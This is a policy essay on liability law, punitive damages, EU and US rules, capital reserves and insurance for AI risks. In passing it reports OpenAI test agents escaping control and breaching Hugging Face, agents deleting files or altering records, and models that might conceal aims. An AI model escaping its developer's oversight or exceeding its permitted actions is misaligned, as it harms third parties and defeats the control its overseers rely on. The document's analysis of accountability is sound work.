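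Even under strict liability, the victim usually has to prove that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the harm. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, the drug accounted for 0.72 of the 1.50 heart attacks and similar events per 100 patients a year, or 48%. On those figures alone, a given patient's heart attack was slightly more likely than not to have happened anyway. Merck nevertheless agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims, so uncertainty about individual cases does not always protect a company.

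An AI model that made users a little more likely to delay seeing a doctor would raise the same problem. But AI companies can keep exact records of what their models said and did, which drug companies cannot do for a tablet. When one agent breaks into one server, the logs may establish the cause, provided a court can make the company produce them.

### Shavell's conditions for relying on lawsuits

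*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with rules set in advance on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works best when a firm understands its risks better than a regulator does. AI developers know more about their own models than any agency does, but far less than a chemical company knows about its solvents. The prospect of a lawsuit may discourage them from investigating the risks, because an engineer's memo warning of a danger can become evidence that the company knew about it and did too little. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive a serious defect, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of frontier models. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay whether or not it had known of the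 danger, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The chance of a suit depends on whether victims notice the harm, can identify who caused it, and have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. If a model's error costs a million people $5 each, few will sue individually. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages in successful suits to make up for the missing ones. If only one victim in four succeeds, each winner should receive four times their harm, so that the company still expects to pay for all the harm.

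Checking an AI system's work with another AI system could make a liability claim less likely to succeed. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) considers professional work such as legal memoranda and argues that a client's model may overlook errors it shares with the model that wrote the document. He cites research in which AI judges tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and his account of the effect on claims is a theoretical model. He doesn't apply it to work that can be checked mechanically, for example by compiling a program.

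Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell reports estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But courts become involved only after harm, whereas regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay and the regulator knows too little about the risks, so using both is generally better. For AI, a regulator could require basic precautions, such as isolating dangerous tests, and liability could give developers a reason to address risks the regulator does not know about.

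### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer has $100 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so it expects to pay at most $100 million a year. It would have a financial reason to reject a precaution that eliminated the danger for $300 million a year, even though the precaution would prevent more than three times that amount in expected harm.

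Weil writes in Noema that once harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it becomes. A disaster costing $100 billion and one costing $10 trillion would ruin it equally. Strict liability does not help, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

A high market value doesn't guarantee that a company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Investors value Anthropic, for example, largely for profits they hope it will make later, and a catastrophe would probably end those hopes before any victim could collect damages.

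Companies can also reduce what they stand to lose by moving hazardous work into small, separate corporations. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to evade liability in this way increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary with few assets. If these caused harm, a court would have to decide whether the parent company should pay. Lawmakers can require minimum assets or insurance for dangerous activities, which gives victims something to collect, but only up to a limit.

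### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss, and US courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also award them when an accident small enough to compensate shows that the developer had risked an uninsurable disaster.

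In the example above, the developer ignores $900 million of expected harm each year. Suppose the same weakness in its methods also has a 10% yearly chance of causing a smaller accident. A punitive award of $9 billion for each smaller accident would restore the missing incentive, because 10% of $9 billion is $900 million. If the chance were only 1%, the award would have to be $90 billion. At 0.2% it would have to be $450 billion, which the developer could not pay.

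The scheme therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil concedes this and says liability is unlikely to deter a disaster that comes without near misses. Liability also doesn't cover a near miss that hurts nobody, because there is no victim to sue.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might prevent the small harms that get them sued without reducing the risk of disaster. For example, a developer whose agents kept deleting customers' files could add automatic backups, which would stop the lawsuits without making the agents any better at obeying instructions. Weil would therefore base the award largely on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both. This is right in principle, but it brings back the problem that strict liability was meant to avoid,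 because a jury would have to estimate how an opaque model's small failures relate to a disaster that has never occurred.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be valid. A $9 billion punitive award for an accident that did $50 million of damage would be 180 times the ordinary damages. Large awards would also give developers more reason to conceal evidence linking a minor accident to a greater danger.

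According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, his framework also includes strict liability and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two colleagues that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He has a good case for harms that developers can pay for, but for sudden catastrophes his own concession supports Ramakrishnan, who wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

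### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Makers also remain responsible for defects that arise later through updates they control.

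The directive's rules on evidence suit opaque systems well. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the maker can then try to disprove it. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of what a claimant should not have to explain.

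Makers can still escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product was under their control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. If they keep it and courts accept that nobody could have found a fault in an AI model's weights, makers of the most opaque products could avoid liability most easily.

The directive also doesn't cover much of what went wrong in 2026. Only individuals can claim, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The model that OpenAI mainly blamed was also one it used only internally.

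In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. A business that loses money because of an AI system must therefore rely on a contract or on the law of whichever country hears the case.

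### Lawsuits instead of new rules in the United States

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new AI regulation. On 9 October the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not say what would happen if they failed to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be or who pays when an AI agent misbehaves.

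Ramakrishnan agrees that much is unsettled. Negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the stricter rules on defective products do not apply. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the claims. Settlements compensate families sooner but give later courts little precedent to follow.

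States are now trying several legal theories at once. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes Florida's June complaint, which combines negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and unfair trade practices. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases. These suits concern chatbots' effects on users, including children. A case that California brought in November is more directly about controlling a frontier model.

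### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A public interest law nonprofit had already sued the company over the same attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI promised closely supervised testing but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Public nuisance is an old category of wrong that covers dangers to the community, such as a polluted river. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered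 changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta, the Attorney General, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

Neither theory requires the state to explain why the models attacked. The complaint calls the breach "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, it will be hard to call the July attack a surprise.

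OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. These may persuade a judge that the company has already made some of the changes Bonta wants, but they do not rebut the claim that it misled people before making them.

The size of the penalty would depend on how a judge counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one, so if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. In another case, California courts counted each misleading communication about pelvic implants as a violation and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum. Such an order would also turn the lawsuit into a form of regulation, with a judge supervising technical precautions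 that an expert agency might understand better.

### Developer, deployer and user

An AI model's behaviour depends on the company that trained it, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. A sensible starting point is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

| | What they control | Harm they should usually pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards, tests before release, internal use | An agent escapes from the developer's own test |
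| Deployer | Instructions, data, permissions, human review | An airline's chatbot misstates the airline's refund policy |
| User | The purpose, and whether to check the result | A lawyer files invented cases without reading them |

The airline example is a real case from 2024, in which a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, now bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

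Responsibility is harder to assign when someone changes a model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He thinks the developer should not pay unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The EU directive similarly treats someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as its manufacturer. This approach is fair to the developer, but it can leave people harmed by open-weight models with a claim against an anonymous person who has no money.

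Several parties may be at fault. If a hospital gives an agent unnecessary access to prescriptions and the developer has ignored reports that the agent alters records, either could have prevented a resulting injury to a patient. Courts can let the patient collect full damages from either one, which can then seek a contribution from the other. The patient then does not have to work out how much of the error came from the agent's weights and how much from the hospital's instructions.

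### Shields for certified developers

Dean Ball proposes limiting developers' liability in return for outside supervision. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and annually audit developers that opt in. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if its own models escaped, so the immunity would not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach.

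Ball argues that nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraudster's calls. The comparison partly holds for a general-purpose tool, but a telephone company can't easily recognise and refuse a fraudulent call, whereas AI developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Removing liability would give developers less reason to improve those refusals beyond what the certificate requires.

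In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's most thorough form of approval shields makers of medical devices from many state-law claims. A year later it ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label does not by itself give the drug's maker similar protection. Shavell's argument for using regulation and liability together favours the rule for drugs, since the company often learns of a danger before the regulator does. The case for a shield is stronger when the examination is thorough and the product stays the same, but neither condition yet holds for frontier models.

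Under this scheme too, developers could choose a lenient examiner. To make the certifying bodies more careful, one suggested amendment would require each to put up money that could help compensate victims. Ball himself allows for limits, such as ending the protection when property damage exceeds $500 million. A suggested revision would lower that threshold considerably and require developers to carry insurance.

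It would be better for courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care than to grant it immunity. A victim could then prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that the developer had hidden a test result. Ball mentions this option for the largest harms. Extending it to smaller ones would still reward certification, but victims would not be left to recover their losses only from whoever misused the model.

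### Harms that lawsuits can reach

Liability is most useful when a harm is limited in size, has an identifiable victim and leaves a record. Examples include a company's chatbot giving wrong advice, or an agent deleting a customer's files or breaking into another firm's server. Courts can decide many such cases from transcripts, permissions and ignored warnings, without an explanation of the model's weights. Negligence law often does not cover financial losses, so victims may need a contract or a new statute to recover them.

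Liability can also cover serious injuries to chatbot users, but it is harder to prove that the chatbot caused them, since illness, family circumstances and other influences may have contributed. Proving causation is harder still when a model slightly increases a common harm across millions of users. Even good statistics may not show which users the model hurt, so a regulator that can order a study is better placed to act than any single plaintiff.

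Liability largely fails when an unknown user misuses an open-weight model and disappears, or when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. In the second case, victims depend on whatever money the law required someone to set aside beforehand.

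## Capital reserves and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers have two main ways to make a company set money aside before it causes harm. They can require it to fund its risks partly with its owners' money, as banks must, or to buy insurance, as operators of nuclear power stations must.

### Reserves and capital in a bank

In everyday speech, a reserve is any money kept back against losses. The term is narrower in banking, where a reserve requirement obliges a bank to hold a share of its customers' deposits in cash or at the central bank, so that it can pay customers who withdraw their money. The euro area requires 1%. The US Federal Reserve cut its requirement to zero in March 2020 and relies on other rules to keep banks supplied with cash.

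A capital requirement limits how much of its funding a bank may borrow, from depositors or anyone else, and makes the owners supply the rest. The bank lends the owners' money along with everyone else's rather than setting it aside, but the owners get theirs back last.

The calculation gives each type of loan a risk weight. A loan of 100 with a weight of 50%, long the standard figure for home loans, counts as 50. If the required ratio is 7%, the bank must fund 3.5 of the loan with its owners' money and can borrow the other 96.5.

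If the bank then loses 2 on the loan, the owners bear the whole loss. If it loses 5, the owners lose their 3.5, and the remaining 1.5 falls on depositors or whoever insures them. Since the owners lose first, they have a reason to care how risky the loans are.

The requirement also slows growth. A bank at its limit that wants to make another 1,000 in such loans must first add 35 of capital, from its profits or from new shareholders. Reint Gropp and colleagues found that when European regulators raised the requirement for some large banks in 2011, the banks met it mainly by lending less, not by raising more capital.

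A regulator can impose these requirements without knowing why any particular borrower will default. But they depend on a good estimate of how much each type of loan can lose, and banks have a financial stake in that estimate.

### Banks' own models and the leverage ratio

In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. A bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, but it also profits from low risk weights, because they reduce the capital it must hold.

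British regulators approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in June 2007. The risk weight on its home loans fell from 50% to about 15%, and in July the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The run had more to do with the bank's dependence on short-term borrowing than with bad loans, but the bank had promised to pay shareholders more just weeks before it needed all its money.

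Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later studied German banks moving to the new system. Loans the banks assessed with their own models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the official risk estimates were too low.

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio that does not use risk weights. It requires a bank's capital to equal at least 3% of everything the bank has lent or invested.

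| Risk weight on a loan of 100 | Capital at 7% of the weighted amount | Capital under the leverage ratio | What the bank must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 15% | 1.05 | 3 | 3 |
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A leverage ratio requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, so on its own it would give banks a reason to favour risky loans that pay more interest. Regulators therefore apply it alongside risk-weighted capital requirements, and a bank must satisfy whichever is stricter.

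### Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

On 10 September 2008, five days before it went bankrupt, the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a risk-weighted capital ratio of about 11%, but its owners' money was less than 5% of its total assets. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England later compared about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006. They found that the simple ratio of capital to assets was better than the risk-weighted ratio at identifying the banks that would fail or need rescuing.

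Silicon Valley Bank would have passed either test. At the end of 2022 its risk-weighted ratio was about 12% and its simple ratio was about 8%. It had invested heavily in government-backed bonds, which have low risk weights because they rarely default. But bonds lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold until repayment were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, while its entire capital was about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed it to keep recording these bonds at their original cost. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

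Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman found that better-capitalised US banks were more likely to survive banking crises. But a capital requirement protects only against the risks used to set it. Silicon Valley Bank's requirement reflected the chance that its bonds would default, but gave almost no weight to the risk of rising interest rates, which ruined the bank. Regulators had centuries of experience with both risks, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

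### What to count and how large a loss to cover

A bank measures its exposure by the money it has lent, but an AI developer has no equally good measure. Revenue is easy to audit, but the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach had no customers, and a developer that gives away its weights may earn nothing from them. Measuring computing power would include internal tests, but it would count an hour spent translating documents the same as an hour spent practising cyberattacks.

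Cyber insurers already rely on rough measures such as a customer's size, its industry and how widely it uses its systems. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that this has kept their total losses under control. A charge that rises with a developer's activity would also discourage it from expanding too fast. But like the leverage ratio, it would cost a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size.

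The second requirement is a loss distribution, which gives the probability of losses of each size. Suppose that serious AI accidents cost at least $10 million and that their costs follow a power law, as those of many kinds of disaster roughly do. The chance that an accident costs more than *x* is then

P(loss > *x*) = ($10 million / *x*)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how common enormous losses are, and a lower value makes them more common. To find the reserve that would cover all but 1 accident in 1,000, set the probability to 0.001 and solve for *x*:

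*x* = $10 million × 1,000^(1/α)

| Tail exponent | Reserve for all but 1 accident in 1,000 | Reserve for all but 1 in 10,000 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $316 million | $1 billion | $20 million |
| 1.5 | $1 billion | $4.6 billion | $30 million |
| 1 | $10 billion | $100 billion | No finite value |

The average is infinite in the last row because each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to it. Accidents costing $10 million to $100 million add about $23 million, those costing $100 million to $1 billion add another $23 million, and so does every larger range. Real losses cannot exceed everything people own, so the true average is finite, but a fair insurance premium would still depend mostly on disasters that nobody has seen.

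No data show which exponent is right for AI. If 25 such accidents gave an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range would still run from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the reserve needed to cover all but 1 accident in 1,000 could be anywhere from about $270 million to about $20 billion. A more capable generation of models could also change the exponent.

Banks had a similar difficulty with losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The 2004 rules let them model these losses and required enough capital to cover them in all but 1 year in 1,000. In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced the models with a formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses. A first capital rule for AI should probably be as crude, for example a fixed sum plus a share of revenue and computing costs. Legislators would have to admit that they chose the figure by judgement.

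The largest developers could afford a large reserve. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, though it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. A bank can keep its capital in loans, many of which would still have some value if the bank failed. An AI company's chips and contracts might be worthless if it failed, so a rule for AI would need to require a reserve in the everyday sense, meaning safe assets that the company cannot spend.

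### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom cause losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, totalling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 0.2%, so $200 million is nearly always enough to pay them.

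Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single fault in it hits them all. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion because all the claims would arrive together. Insuring more businesses that use the same model would not reduce the reserve needed per customer.

Using several developers' models may help less than hoped. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a reason to be cautious about treating developers as independent risks, although wrong answers on a test are not accidents and two models will sometimes choose the same wrong answer by chance.

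The American insurer AIG made a mistake of this kind before 2008. It sold protection against losses on bonds backed by home loans. When house prices fell across the country, its customers all demanded money at the same time, and the US government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescuing it. Anyone who sells insurance against AI failures needs capital rules as much as the developers do.

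No reserve is large enough to cover every harm, because money cannot compensate people who have died. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A capital rule could still slow a developer's growth and give its owners more to lose, but those are the only reasons to apply it to such risks.

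### The layers of nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, American insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would not offer enough cover for a large one. Electricity companies would not build reactors without that cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it renewed in 2024 until 2065. The Act requires operators of large reactors to arrange two layers of funds to compensate the public for accidents.

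| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second | Every operator, after an accident at any plant | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year |
| Above these | Congress decides | Nothing fixed in advance |

With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. The money pays people harmed by an accident whether the operator or a supplier was at fault, so victims do not have to work out which. In return, the operators owe nothing above the total, which is a subsidy. By comparison, the owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen, or over $60 billion, in compensation since the 2011 accident.

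The second layer gave each operator a reason to watch the others. Reddy writes that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations emerged partly because operators saw that another company's negligence could cost them money. The industry founded the institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, examine each plant about every two years.

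The operators also own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, meaning an insurer owned by its customers. It covers damage to the members' own plants and the cost of outages, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. People who cite nuclear insurance as a model sometimes overlook this difference. Companies readily pool money to protect their own property, but Congress had to pass a law to make nuclear operators do the same for harm to the public.

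Peer inspection had limits too. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute's pressure helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

The insurers seem to have judged the risk sensibly. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. The insurers' figure proved roughly right. There have been too few serious accidents for this to be more than a modest success, but the insurers, who had their own money at stake, were less optimistic than the government.

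Several proposals would copy this structure for AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for catastrophes. A fund like the nuclear one would be large enough for many accidents, including one on the scale of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide. But Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion, about 1,000 times the nuclear total. The federal government would in effect insure any AI disaster on that scale.

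### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

Without compulsion, insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, issued three optional clauses excluding generative AI from January 2026. Bauer also lists an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November such exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders had not checked for them.

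In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) argues that government should help build a market in which insurance speeds up AI adoption. Some businesses will hesitate to use a tool that their insurer refuses to cover, but if insurers have withdrawn because they cannot estimate the losses, some of that hesitation is reasonable.

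New companies such as Armilla AI and Testudo offer dedicated AI cover, but for limited risks. Trout discussed larger policies with insurers for *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He expects that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.5% or less, which is at most $1.5 million for the same amount of cover. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

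In the prospectus it published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors may sue over any they leave out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence that insurance may be inadequate, since Anthropic has tried to buy some.

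Insurance did not fully pay for one of Anthropic's ordinary losses, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company has also promised to reimburse some losses without an upper limit. Such promises reassure customers but leave the risk with Anthropic.

Insurers that have not excluded AI may be covering more than they realise, because an old policy against fire or business interruption can apply whatever the cause. AI could cause the same problems as terrorism did for American insurers, which had given that risk little thought before the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. They then limited or withdrew their cover, and some construction projects stopped because lenders insisted on insurance. The government had to step in to share the losses.

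As a useful by-product of that programme, federal rules require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. It would cost very little and would make insurers find out which of their policies would have to pay, although it would not reveal the tail exponent.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

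In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that frontier developers form their own mutual insurer. It would set standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Members would pay premiums based on their risks and level of activity. All three have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops the standards and audits that AI insurers would need, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

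Trout's earlier paper describes a law that could create such a mutual. It would require only frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes, but the required cover would be perhaps $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the largest companies would then insure themselves and no outsider would examine the risk. If developers failed to agree on a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

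One argument for a mutual is that it could borrow inspectors from AI developers, which employ most of the people who understand frontier models. These inspectors would work for companies that lose money if the inspectors overlook a danger, whereas the evaluators described earlier depend on developers' goodwill. A mutual also benefits from research that no single developer would fund, because it gains when all its members become safer.

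But electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing one another their control rooms. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn valuable secrets. Many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete fiercely, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), but a law firm can discuss a missed deadline without revealing how it does its best work. An AI mutual would need its own permanent inspectors, with a ban on returning to a rival developer for a year or two after they leave.

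A mutual with only five or six members also spreads risk badly. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, each of six developers would have to be ready to pay about $2.7 billion. They could probably pay that today. But after a disaster, investors and customers might abandon every AI company at once, just when the members had to pay. The members should therefore pay in most of the money beforehand.

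The mutual could also raise money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, which companies already use to insure against earthquakes. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their investment if a defined event occurs. Because they put up the money at the start, it is available whatever happens to the developers. The interest rate would also provide a public estimate of the risk from people with no stake in selling AI. Defining the event is hard, however, because an AI catastrophe has no equivalent of an earthquake's magnitude.

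A more forceful proposal, published by Lawfare, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. This resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance, and it might lead developers to form a mutual insurer without being required to. It would also make a careful company pay for a reckless rival whose decisions it could not control. That seems fair only if the careful company gets some power over the rival, such as a right to inspect it, and the law limits how much each company can owe.

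### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia found that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths. The benefit of compulsory insurance for AI therefore depends on whether insurers would reduce the danger by more than the cover increased it.

Leaks from petrol stations' underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance premiums can reduce accidents. Cleaning up a leak is expensive, and many American states ran funds that paid for it and charged careful and careless owners the same. One state closed its fund in the 1990s, and owners then had to buy cover from private insurers, who charged more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared leaks in that state before and after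 the change with leaks in states that kept their funds, and found that the change had reduced leaks by more than 20%. This suggests that a flat levy on AI developers would be a poor substitute for premiums that depend on their precautions, though the study compared two kinds of cover and so does not show that insurance is better than none.

Insurers have also paid for research that helped everyone. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which checked Waymo's crash record. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the institute's ratings are honest because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and his colleagues count the institute's work among the causes of a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, better medicine and government rules also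 contributed, and nobody has measured how much of the fall was due to insurers.

Cyber insurance has a worse record. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but made the next attack easier. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude from cases like these that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Trout agrees that the danger is real and that insurers do little for customers with small policies, because the premiums would not pay for an inspection.

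He finds better results where one specialised insurer covers a few large and similar risks. American Nuclear Insurers has permanent staff engineers who regularly inspect power stations, and it sets each plant's premium partly by what they find. Frontier AI is closer to this case than the risks covered by cyber insurance are, because it has few developers and potentially enormous losses. But there is no agreed way to inspect AI models. A nuclear engineer can check whether a valve closes, but an insurer's expert would find it as hard as any other auditor to judge whether a model is concealing an aim. Until that changes, AI insurers will do best to insist on precautions they can verify, such as isolated test environments and working automatic stops, as cyber insurers now insist on a second check at login.

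The liability rule affects what insurers ask for. Courts judge negligence largely by what other companies in the industry do. If one mutual insurer covered every frontier developer, raising the common standard would expose any member that fell short to more claims, so under negligence the mutual might prefer to leave the standard low. Strict liability would remove that motive. A law that makes AI insurance compulsory should therefore impose strict liability for the catastrophes it covers. It should also require insurers to pass their incident findings to the regulator, which would make hiring lawyers to suppress those findings much less useful.
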